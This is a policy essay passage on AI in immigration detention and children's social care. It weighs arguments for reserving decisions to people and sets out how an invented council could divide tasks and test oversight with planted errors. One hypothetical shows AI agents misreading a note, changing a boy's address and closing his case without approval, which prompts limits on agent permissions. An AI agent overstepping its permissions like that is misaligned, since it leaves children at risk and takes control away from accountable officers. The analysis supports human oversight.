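Even when detention is mandatory, somebody has to decide whether the rule applies to a particular person, and software can get that wrong. Evans and Koulish found that the Risk Classification Assessment wrongly treated some people with removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges off the list of grounds for it. ICE then told these people in their paperwork that they had no right to ask a judge to review their detention, so they had to insist on a hearing anyway.

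Software can reasonably search for the conviction or date of entry that would make detention mandatory. An officer should then check the record against the statute, and the detainee should see the record and provision ICE is relying on. A detainee whom the program has confused with his brother could point that out immediately, but only if he has seen the record.

The 2017 software change had much the same effect as a mandatory detention rule, but it applied to people whom Congress had left eligible for release. If ICE wanted that result, it should have asked Congress for it.

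## Arguments for and against reserving decisions to people

The law now reserves most detention and care decisions for people, but legislatures can change that. Congress can order the detention of a whole class of people, and Parliament could let software decide which children go into care. Whether they should change the law depends partly on how accurate the software becomes.

Machines will probably make fewer mistakes than people at some tasks. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* in which its AI system, MAI-DxO, and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36%. On more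 typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. A similar system might be better than most doctors at telling an accidental fracture from a deliberate one.

Many questions in a care case cannot be checked later, as a medical diagnosis often can. For example, nobody can observe how a child in foster care would have fared at home. Whether a mother gives the care that it is "reasonable to expect" of a parent, in the words of the Children Act 1989, is partly a moral question.

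To test the arguments for human decisions, assume that someone has solved these problems. Suppose judges decide 1,000 removal cases a year and get 100 wrong, either by removing a child who would have been safe at home or by leaving a child in danger. A machine deciding the same cases would get 60 wrong. Anyone who wants judges to keep deciding has to explain why 40 more children a year should suffer a wrong decision.

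The four main arguments support different arrangements. One is a human decision, where a judge hears and decides the case. Another is human accountability alone, where an AI decides and a named official answers for the result. A third is only a right of appeal, where an AI decides and the family can ask a person to decide again.

| Argument | Main premise | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Someone must explain the decision and take the blame if it is wrong | Human accountability |
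| Legitimacy | Only public officials may use force in the public's name | Human decision where the law calls for judgement |
| Reciprocity | Judges should be open to judgment themselves | Human decision, mainly on guilt and punishment |
| Individual attention | A person is owed a hearing as well as a correct result | Human decision on grave matters, and a right of appeal on lesser ones |

### The case for the more accurate decision-maker

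The argument from accuracy is that the law should prefer whichever makes fewer errors, a person or an AI system. A four-year-old sent back to a violent home is hurt just as badly whether a judge or an AI made the mistake, and people decide inconsistently and with bias.

In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. According to *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites research on domestic violence cases, which estimated that letting a model choose whom to release could cut the rate of repeat offending from 20% to 10%.

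A common argument for human review is that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious employee looked into the result and found the error. But Huq points out that some people whom the machine classified correctly will also ask for a review, and some of them will persuade the reviewer to reverse the decision. Wealthier people may be more likely to try. In a bail case, reversing a correct decision could lead to a serious assault.

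Huq therefore rejects a general right to a human decision and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that uses sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also concludes that the European version of the right has failed on every justification offered for it. He would involve people "before, after, and above the loop", which presumably includes designing systems, reviewing their results and supervising their use.

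Huq's argument still allows for some reserved decisions. He would keep machines away from decisions that need a moral judgement, which include much of what a family court does. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, similarly respond to the accuracy argument by saying that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

But Huq based this limit on what the technology could do, and he was writing in 2020 about models that predict a defined outcome. Current language models can apply a broad standard to a set of facts and write reasons. If they come to do this as well as judges, the case for human judges will have to rest on something other than ability.

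Another reply, which holds even if the machine is more accurate, is that the total number of mistakes doesn't show what kind they are. Suppose judges make 100 mistakes, of which 40 are wrongful removals and 60 are children left in danger, while the machine makes 60, of which 55 are wrongful removals and 5 are children left in danger. The machine makes fewer mistakes but wrongly breaks up 15 more families. Accuracy alone can't settle whether that is an improvement. Somebody has to decide how to weigh one kind of mistake against the other, as the US Supreme Court did in *Santosky* when it treated wrongly ending parental rights as worse than wrongly preserving them.

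The other reply is that a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer wronged families, because the state may bring more cases. Huq accepts that requiring a human decision slows the state down, and that easier machine decisions could lead it to use its powers more often. If the authorities brought 3,000 cases a year instead of 1,000, a machine that got 6% wrong would make 180 mistakes, more than the judges made before. Some of the extra cases would protect children whom nobody had helped, so slowness is not always a benefit.

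### Answerability

When the state takes a child, someone must be able to explain why, accept blame for a bad decision and face a sanction for a careless one. A program can produce an explanation, but it cannot be fired or imprisoned, so a person must be answerable for the decision.

A person can be accountable for a decision without making it. Under the *Carltona* principle, ministers answer for thousands of decisions they have never seen. Lord Sales, in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), describes a Swedish arrangement that goes further. The national student finance board fully automates some decisions about loan repayments, but the law requires its officers to take responsibility for them, edit the standard wording and sign. People also control the appeals.

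Signing for a decision is a poor safeguard if the signer has no control over it. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technological system.

A plan in Nevada shows how an agency could create such a position. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an AI tool would draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign each ruling, so a wrong ruling would still carry the referee's name. But a referee can hardly check a hearing transcript in five minutes. If the referee disagreed with a draft, they would revise it and the agency would investigate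 the discrepancy, so they could avoid an investigation only by agreeing.

A screener might close a report about a toddler because an AI tool gave it a low risk score. If the child dies, an inquiry will ask the screener to explain, although a director chose the tool and set the workload.

People should therefore be held responsible for what they control. The screener should answer for ignoring a clear allegation in the report, the director for a tool that routinely underestimates the danger to babies, and the supplier for hiding a known fault. Fining the supplier might prevent more mistakes than disciplining the screener.

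Answerability is an argument for human accountability, but an official who answers for a machine's decision may be unable to give the explanation a person wants. A mother who has lost custody of her son may want to know why the judge believed his father and not her. If a machine made the decision, the official can describe its data and testing, but did not weigh the two accounts. Huq replies that people build their reasons into a system when they design it, and that courts and officials often act without giving reasons. Many minor rulings do come without reasons, but that is a poor justification for giving a mother less explanation when she has lost custody of her child.

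### Legitimacy

The nature of some acts depends on who performs them. A man who locks a burglar in his cellar for two years has kidnapped him, even if a court would have imposed a two-year sentence.

Dorfman and Harel, in *The Case Against Privatization*, apply this idea to private prisons and mercenaries. They argue that even when a private company does everything the state tells it to, its conduct does not count as the state's own. Punishment is supposed to express the public's condemnation of a crime, and they argue that a company cannot do that for the public. Their *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) extends the argument to algorithms, whose decisions they say cannot count as made in the public's name.

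#### The Israeli private prison

In 2004 Israel's parliament authorised one private prison, near Beersheba, for up to 800 inmates. The Supreme Court struck the law down by eight votes to one in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), before the prison had opened.

Most of the majority based their decision on the transfer of power itself. They reasoned that the state may take away someone's liberty only to serve an essential public interest, and that a profit-making company acts mainly for a private one. Most of them also held that the arrangement violated the inmates' dignity by making them a means to the company's profit. The petitioners had also warned that a company would treat inmates worse than the state did, but most of the majority doubted that this was a sufficient ground, because nobody could be certain it would happen.

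Justice Procaccia went further. She accepted that the law was mainly meant to improve inmates' lives by reducing overcrowding and adding rehabilitation programmes, but she still thought it unconstitutional, because the moral authority to imprison someone depends on organs of the state exercising it. Her opinion is about as close as a court has come to considering whether a machine that decides more accurately than people should replace them, because she found that a real benefit to the people affected could not justify transferring the power away from the state.

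Justice Levy, who dissented, thought the state had only exchanged its powers for supervisory ones. He wanted to let the prison open and see how it performed. In *The Israeli Supreme Court Decision to Invalidate Prison Privatization*, Medina reads part of the ruling as resting on a prediction that companies will abuse their power, and criticises the court's analysis as "profoundly non-empirical". Dozens of countries have private prisons, so evidence was available.

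#### Does the ruling apply to software?

Most of the judges' reasoning concerned profit, but a system that a court owned and ran would make none. A detention tool whose supplier earned a fee for each person detained would be much more like the Israeli prison. Procaccia's reasoning could cover both systems, but only if software run by a court does not count as part of the state.

Volokh (2026) traces the wider dispute to two views of what the state is for. On the Lockean view (after John Locke), the state is merely an instrument for protecting people's liberty, while on the Kantian view (after Immanuel Kant), liberty cannot exist without the state. Someone who sees the state as an instrument has little reason to refuse a better instrument. Dorfman and Harel's position differs from Kant's, but they also think it matters who acts, not just how well.

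The best reply to Dorfman and Harel is that a parliament acts in the public's name and could authorise the machine. This seems convincing when the legislature has already made the choice. If the law requires the police to release a suspect after 36 hours unless a court has extended the detention, software that unlocked the cell door on time would be carrying out Parliament's decision.

The argument from legitimacy supports a human decision where the law calls for judgement, but only public control of the system where the law lays down a fixed rule. Parliament left the standard of "significant harm", for example, open for someone to apply to each family. If a machine applies it, no public official has decided that the child's suffering is serious enough. Better technology would not remove this objection, and *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) likewise expects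 its concerns about public administration to persist even if developers overcome bias and opacity.

Boehmer (2024) notes that people generally see algorithms' decisions as less legitimate than humans' decisions, and that adding a person may increase perceived legitimacy even if it makes the decisions worse. An agency could exploit this by employing someone just to sign off on an algorithm's decisions, creating the false reassurance that Green warned about.

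### Reciprocity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that judgment is democratic partly because those who judge could one day be judged themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft, for example, could later be tried for theft. In their view, people who could change places with the defendant are governing themselves, and they judge knowing that they could have been the one on trial. A machine has no liberty or children to lose, and they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants.

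In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue for human judgment even if machines become "demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense". They add that reciprocity encourages mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reciprocity is valuable because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. For example, if reciprocity matters because it restrains judges from being cruel, a legislature could cap the penalties a machine may impose. This answers the argument about results, but not the claim that being judged by an equal matters in itself.

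A second difficulty with requiring reciprocity is that human decision-makers often don't meet that standard either. An immigration judge who is an American citizen cannot be deported for overstaying a visa, so the requirement would count against that judge as well as against a machine. Family court judges come closer to meeting it, since many have children whom a court could in principle remove, although a wealthy judge may never seriously fear that outcome.

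Mercy also poses more risk to others in child protection than in sentencing. A judge who gives a thief a lighter sentence out of compassion mostly affects the thief, but one who returns a baby to a violent home out of pity for the mother puts the baby at risk. English law makes the child's welfare the court's paramount consideration. Huq adds that nobody is entitled to mercy, so it cannot support a *right* to a human judge. A defendant might still reasonably want to appear before someone who can show it.

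Reciprocity is therefore a good argument for human juries and judges in criminal trials, where the state blames and punishes. It is a weaker argument for having people decide whether to remove children, and a very weak one for having them decide immigration cases.

### Individual attention

A person facing detention may want to be heard even if the hearing won't change the result. Lord Sales cites *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a UK Supreme Court case about prisoners who had been refused oral hearings. In that case, Lord Reed drew on the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's idea that the law should treat people as "beings capable of explaining themselves". On this view, a parole board treats a prisoner badly if it doesn't listen to him, even if it reaches the right answer.

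Lord Sales does not think every decision engages this interest. He doubts that an automatic fine for parking on a double yellow line insults anyone, as long as the driver can challenge it and offer special reasons.

Huq doubts that human hearings are as respectful as this argument assumes. A rushed official may humiliate a parent or dislike her, and a mother might tell a program about her drinking more readily than she would tell a stranger. He suggests that the wish for a human listener may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

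He could be right about many benefit claims. But a mother at a removal hearing usually wants to change the mind of someone who has the power to send her child home, and to see that person consider what she says. This argument would weaken if future parents were content to make their case to a machine, but the law has to treat today's parents decently.

#### Evidence about this person

Individual attention can also mean judging people on evidence about themselves. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop displays a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers that the screen is probably blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both may be right, but only the friend's belief depends on what the screen was showing.

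A risk score based on similar families resembles the owner's guess because it would be the same whether or not this father hit his son last night. Huq thinks this matters when the state assigns blame for past events, partly because such evidence does not deter anyone. A father has less reason to restrain himself if his behavior won't change the score. Huq sees no such objection to using statistics for predictions. Care cases involve both past events and predictions, since a court may have to decide what happened to the boy and what is likely to happen next.

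However, machines can also examine individual evidence, and judges sometimes rely on stereotypes. An AI system that analysed the boy's X-ray would be using evidence about him. This part of the argument is therefore a reason to use better evidence, but it does not by itself show that the judge must be human.

#### When an appeal is enough

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right would preserve much of a hearing's value while letting a machine make the first decision. It suits decisions that an authority can correct later, such as refusing a family a place on a parenting course.

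Appeals work badly when the harm cannot be undone or when nobody is likely to appeal. A person who wins an appeal after three days in a cell cannot get the three days back, and a baby who spends six months with foster carers may no longer recognise her parents. If a machine wrongly decides that a child is safe at home, the parents are unlikely to object and the child may not know about the decision.

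A person should normally hear the case before an authority removes a child or detains someone for a long time. In an emergency, a constable may have to act before anyone can hold a hearing, but that is a reason to hold one soon afterwards. For less serious decisions that an authority can reverse, a right of appeal to a person may be enough.

### How many mistakes is a human decision worth?

Even if these arguments are right, the 40 extra mistakes would still happen. Anyone who reserves removal decisions to judges should acknowledge that some children will suffer for the sake of legitimacy and a fair hearing.

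Keeping the decision with judges may add fewer than 40 mistakes, because judges can use the machine's findings. If they made 70 mistakes with its help instead of 100, keeping the decision with them would add 10 mistakes compared with handing it over. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines one such arrangement, in which a language model helps draft the judgment while the judge controls the reasoning and remains responsible for the result. The Colorado screening trial suggests that people can make better decisions with a score, but the help may not work as intended. Most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm did worse than it would have.

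Keeping the decision with judges would be harder to defend if the gap were much larger. If judges with the machine's help still made 100 mistakes a year and the machine alone made 5, leaving the decision to them would mean 95 more wrongly decided cases. Few parents would accept that risk to their own child to keep a judge in charge of the decision.

Even if a system is far better than any doctor at recognising deliberate fractures, the law could separate the factual question from the decision. A court should have to see the system's finding and give strong reasons for rejecting it. The judge would still decide whether the child could live safely with her grandmother, and have to explain that decision to the parents.

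## Drawing up and testing a division of tasks

An agency considering an AI system has to turn these rules and arguments into instructions for its staff. Many English councils started using AI before they had a plan for it. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports on a November 2025 survey answered by 110 of the 151 councils responsible for children's social care. Of those 110, 79% used AI in children's services, but only 4% had an AI strategy specifically for them. Another 38% had a strategy for the whole council, and 74% had guidance for staff.

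### The procedure

Suppose a supplier offers an invented English council, Northmere, a system to "manage referrals". The council could divide the work in six steps:

1. **List the tasks.** "Manage referrals" covers several, including writing down the call, searching old records, choosing a response and closing the case. Each entry should be small enough for one person to do and get wrong.
2. **Find the legal holder of each task.** This may be a constable, a court or the council itself.
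3. **Mark what the law reserves,** using the statute's wording, any state of mind it requires and the seriousness of the power.
4. **Assign the remaining tasks** to software, staff or both.
5. **Name who answers** for each decision and for the tool.
6. **Test the arrangement** before staff use it on real cases, and again whenever the software changes.

The second step needs care because the Children Act gives most of these tasks to "the local authority" without saying who within it should do them. Other statutes list who may act for a council. The *Local Government Act 1972* allows a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another authority to do so. Children's social care is normally the responsibility of the council's executive, which is a leader or mayor with a cabinet. For those functions, the *Local Government Act 2000* lists the executive, its members and committees, area committees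 and officers.

Neither list includes software. An officer can presumably use software to help, but Northmere should be able to name the officer who made each decision. In the table below, "council" means an officer authorised to act for the council. The second column contains the law, and the others contain mostly suggestions for good practice.

| Task | Legal holder | What AI may do | What the person must do | What the council logs |
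|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe a call about a child | Council | Transcribe, flag urgent words | Listen, respond to immediate danger, correct the transcript | Recording, draft, corrections |
| Search earlier records | Council | List matches with links | Confirm that they concern this child | Searches, rejected matches |
| Choose a response to the referral | Council | Sort the queue, summarise the history | Read the whole referral and decide within one working day | Documents opened, AI output shown, reasons |
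| Update the case record | Council | Propose a change and cite its source | Approve changes to identity, household or risk | Old and new entries, source, approver |
| Close a case | Council | Draft the closing note, list unfinished work | Decide, and write the reason | Who closed it, why, what they had read |
| Start child protection enquiries | Council | Collect information from police, health and schools | Judge whether there is reasonable cause to suspect significant harm | Facts relied on, any disagreement |
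| See the child | Council, or someone it authorises | Schedule the visit, transcribe it | Meet the child and find out what the child wants | Date, the child's own words |
| Write the assessment | Council | Turn the social worker's notes into a draft | Reach a conclusion first, then check the draft | First conclusion, draft, edits |
| Remove a child in an emergency | A constable, or a court by order | Send facts with links to the records | Constable or judge: decide on the facts | Facts sent, time, reasons |
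| Apply for a care order | Council applies; only the court can make the order | Build a chronology, fill in forms | Senior manager: decide to apply. Judge: decide the case | Who authorised it, evidence, AI-drafted passages |

Official standards support having a person decide well before a case reaches court. The Department for Education's *Lead Child Protection Practitioner standards* (2026) set out what it expects of the social workers who will lead child protection work in the new multi-agency teams. Before enquiries start, the council normally holds a strategy discussion with the police and other agencies. The standards call the decision to hold one a "high-impact child protection intervention", because it affects the child's immediate safety and the quality of what follows. Software that booked these meetings automatically whenever a score passed a threshold would be making that decision.

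### AI agents that change records

An AI agent can take several steps towards a goal on its own, such as reading an email, updating a record and closing a case. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes sessions held between June and October 2026 for hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff. Agents built for particular tasks were already a topic at these sessions. In the Local Government Association's survey, 16% of councils used simpler, rule-following software to automate tasks in their case management systems.

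One agent's mistake can lead to another's. Suppose a school tells Northmere that a boy's mother "has gone to stay with her sister in Leeds". One agent misreads this as the whole family moving and changes the boy's address. A second agent sees that the new address is outside the area and closes the case, even though the boy is still at home with his stepfather, the man the original referral was about.

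The closure would be wrong even if the boy had moved. Under section 47 of the Children Act, a council making enquiries about a child who seems to live in another area must consult the authority there.

Northmere can prevent this by limiting the agent's account so that it can draft a change of address or case status but not save it. That is safer than an instruction not to close cases, which the agent might misapply. The agent could still save minor, easily reversed changes, such as filing a letter under the right heading. A Nottinghamshire procedure, *Initial referrals*, requires a social worker to record the reason for closing a case even when the council has only given advice. An agent that closed these seemingly easy cases would remove that check.

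Doing nothing can have the same effect as closing a case. If an agent ranks a referral near the bottom every morning, three weeks may pass before anyone opens it. When a council does not go to court, the Children Act requires it to consider reviewing the case later. An officer should make that decision too, and the agent can enter the date in the calendar.

Northmere should therefore give every open referral a deadline, after which it goes to a named manager. The manager needs a daily list of cases that no person has opened, with the oldest first. If the agent ordered that list, it could put a referral near the bottom for a second time.

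#### Who answers for the agent

In slides from the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Victorian Privacy Network* (2026), a session for public sector staff, the privacy consultant Jodie Siganto recommends naming an accountable owner in writing, not just "IT" or "the vendor". The owner must have real authority to approve the decisions the AI agent takes. Before launch, the agency should run a "something went wrong" exercise and check that a person can pause or override an action already under way.

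Northmere could use the boy's case as the exercise. The owner would have to explain why the case was closed, reopen it and find every other case with the same mistake. To do that, the owner needs to know which version of the software handled each case, and Miller lists version records among the documents an agency should keep.

Siganto suggests that a person should approve sensitive or irreversible actions in advance, while periodic checks are enough for low-risk ones. Closing a case belongs with the actions that need approval. A manager can reopen the case with one click, but the child may have spent the intervening weeks in danger.

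### Testing whether the person really decides

The table assigns the important decisions to a person, but a busy manager might still approve whatever the software recommends. Northmere can check for this in several ways.

#### Time

A manager who approves 60 cases in a seven-hour shift has at most seven minutes for each, with no breaks. If a file takes 20 minutes to read, the manager can read only 21 of the 60 files in that shift. Reading all 60 would take 20 hours, so the council needs about three managers or a much shorter queue.

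An average can also mislead in the other direction. If 45 of the cases are simple requests that take two minutes and only 15 are full files, one manager can finish in six and a half hours. Northmere should therefore compare the time available with the time each type of case needs.

Having enough time to read the file does not prove that anyone read it, so Northmere also needs a log of which documents were opened, like the one suggested for barring referrals.

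#### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Many agencies would first count how often staff reject the software's recommendations. Suppose three teams each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 20 of them, an override rate of 2%:

| Team | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 200 | 20 | 180 |

All three teams overrode the software at the same rate, but with different results. Team A caught every mistake. Team B caught none and rejected 20 good recommendations. Team C was right each time it disagreed with the software, but missed 180 mistakes. The council can therefore learn little from the override rate until it knows how often the software is wrong. Even a high rate would not show that staff are catching mistakes, because they may be rejecting good advice.

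#### Seeded errors

A better test is to plant wrong recommendations and count how many of them staff catch. Suppose Northmere plants 50 and staff catch 35, a rate of 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If the council planted only 10 and staff caught 7, the interval would be about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be much use. With 200 planted and 140 caught, it would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

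The overall rate can hide a serious weakness. Staff who catch 35 of 50 planted errors might have caught all 20 recommendations that contradict the file but only 15 of the 30 that leave something out, such as an older sister's allegation. Northmere should plant several kinds of error and report the catch rate for each separately, although the interval for each kind will be wider.

Someone who rejected every recommendation would score 100%, so the test must also count how many correct recommendations staff reject. Staff who know they are taking a test will read more carefully than usual, so the council can tell them that tests happen without saying when, and spread the planted cases over several weeks of ordinary work.

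The planted cases should be redacted copies of old files for which experienced social workers have agreed on the right response. The system must block any action on them, so that nobody phones a real school about a test case. False recommendations should not be planted in live cases, because testing a manager that way would put a child at risk.

#### What to do with the result

Whether 70% is good enough depends on how often the software is wrong and how well staff managed before. Suppose Northmere receives 4,000 referrals a year and the software wrongly recommends closing 3% of them, or 120. If staff catch 70% of these errors, they will wrongly close 36 referrals. Given the interval around the 70%, that number could be between about 23 and 53.

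If staff without the software wrongly closed 60 cases a year, the new arrangement is probably an improvement. If they wrongly closed 30, the test cannot show whether the arrangement is better or worse, and the council should run a larger test before going ahead. Both conclusions assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

Published research can't replace a local test. *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), a bibliography from the National Children's Advocacy Center, summarises a 2025 review of eleven studies of predictive models in child protection. The reviewers found an unclear or high risk of bias in every study, meaning flaws in the research could have distorted its results. Only four of the models accounted for fairness between groups.

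### Common failures and their remedies

**Defaults that favour coercion.** A form may preselect the harshest response and require an explanation only from staff who change it. Removing the milder choices is worse, as releases from immigration detention fell by half after ICE's tool could no longer recommend release. Northmere could reasonably make a visit the default for high-risk reports, because the social worker may find the family safe. It should never preselect a child's removal or a court application. The form should show every lawful response, including an offer of help and no further action, and require a reason whichever one the manager chooses.

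A manager who sees an AI summary first may never open the referral. The screen should show the caller's full account before the summary and link each statement in the summary to its source. If managers still decide from the summary, the queue is probably too long, and reminding them again to read the file won't fix that.

Northmere should track what happens after social workers reject a recommendation, to check whether they can disagree with the software in practice. If they reject 40 recommendations in a month and their managers reinstate 38, the social workers have little influence. The managers may have been right, so a senior colleague from another team should read a sample of the 40 cases. Rejecting a recommendation should also take no longer than accepting it, apart from the time needed to write the reason.

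A division of tasks needs a fallback for when the system fails or is switched off. An emergency switch that stops an agent is of little use if nobody can do its work. If the system fails on a Friday evening, staff still have to take calls, find a child's history and reach the police, so they need a recent copy of the essential records, a phone list and practice. Northmere could have them practise by working without the software for half a day each quarter. This would also show whether staff are losing the ability to screen a referral unaided, a risk that participants raised at a roundtable described in Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026).

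### How this compares with current guidance

The British Association of Social Workers, a professional body, published early advice in *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025). It says the level of checking should match the importance of the task, so that recommendations drawn from an assessment get more scrutiny than the minutes of a routine meeting. It also says that employers should provide training and appoint a senior practice lead for AI, and that the social worker is ultimately accountable for using the output.

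That is fair for a note the social worker has checked, but less fair for an agent that acts overnight or a queue that allows seven minutes per file. Northmere should name a manager who is accountable for the agent and the queue. BASW says employers should not use the time AI saves to justify bigger caseloads, and a council that ignored this would soon fail the time test.

Participants in Social Work England's roundtable went further and said that AI should not play "any role in making decisions about someone's care". Read literally, this would rule out even an AI-generated chronology that a manager consults before deciding. In the table, a person makes each decision, which probably addresses the participants' main concern. They also debated whether detailed guidance would become outdated too quickly, and whether it would undermine social workers' responsibility for their own use of AI. A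 council's own table can be specific and stay current if someone revises it whenever the software changes.

The *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care* from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, states that automated decisions that significantly affect children or families are "not permitted". This is a sensible rule for staff, but it overstates the law, because the UK's 2025 Act allows such decisions under narrow conditions.

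The closest official equivalent to the six steps is the Department for Education's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), which is not binding. It has ten stages, from identifying the problem to testing, monitoring and retiring the tool. Northmere should borrow the first stage, because it may find that it doesn't need an agent, and the last, because it should know from the start how to get its records out when the contract ends. The six steps also cover who holds each power and include a direct test of the people using the tool. Participants in Social Finance's sessions treated human involvement as a "red line" and concluded that quality checks need rethinking now that AI is also involved. Seeded errors would be a practical place to start.

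### The cost in time

A rough estimate for Northmere's first year might look like this:

| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing up the table | Three people, two hours for each of ten tasks | 60 |
| Preparing 50 planted cases | 30 minutes each | 25 |
| Reviewing the planted cases | 20 minutes each | 17 |
| Second reading of a 5% sample | 200 referrals, 20 minutes each | 67 |
| Total | | 169 |

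If the software saves ten minutes on each of 4,000 referrals, it saves about 667 hours. The procedure uses a quarter of that time, which seems reasonable for finding out whether the safeguards work. It should take less time in later years unless the software changes often.

A council with only 600 referrals would save 100 hours and spend about 112. It could share planted cases with its neighbours. Alternatively, the Local Government Association and the Department for Education could supply a common set through the data and digital centre they are designing for children's services. Each council would still have to test its own staff, because a manager with 20 cases a day may catch errors that a manager with 60 would miss. A small council could also limit the software to transcription, which needs a much shorter table.

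These estimates leave out the time managers will spend reading the file again, which could be larger than any item they include. If most of the ten minutes saved came from managers no longer reading the file, making them read it again will remove most of the saving. Northmere should run a trial to find out before it cuts any posts based on the supplier's figures.
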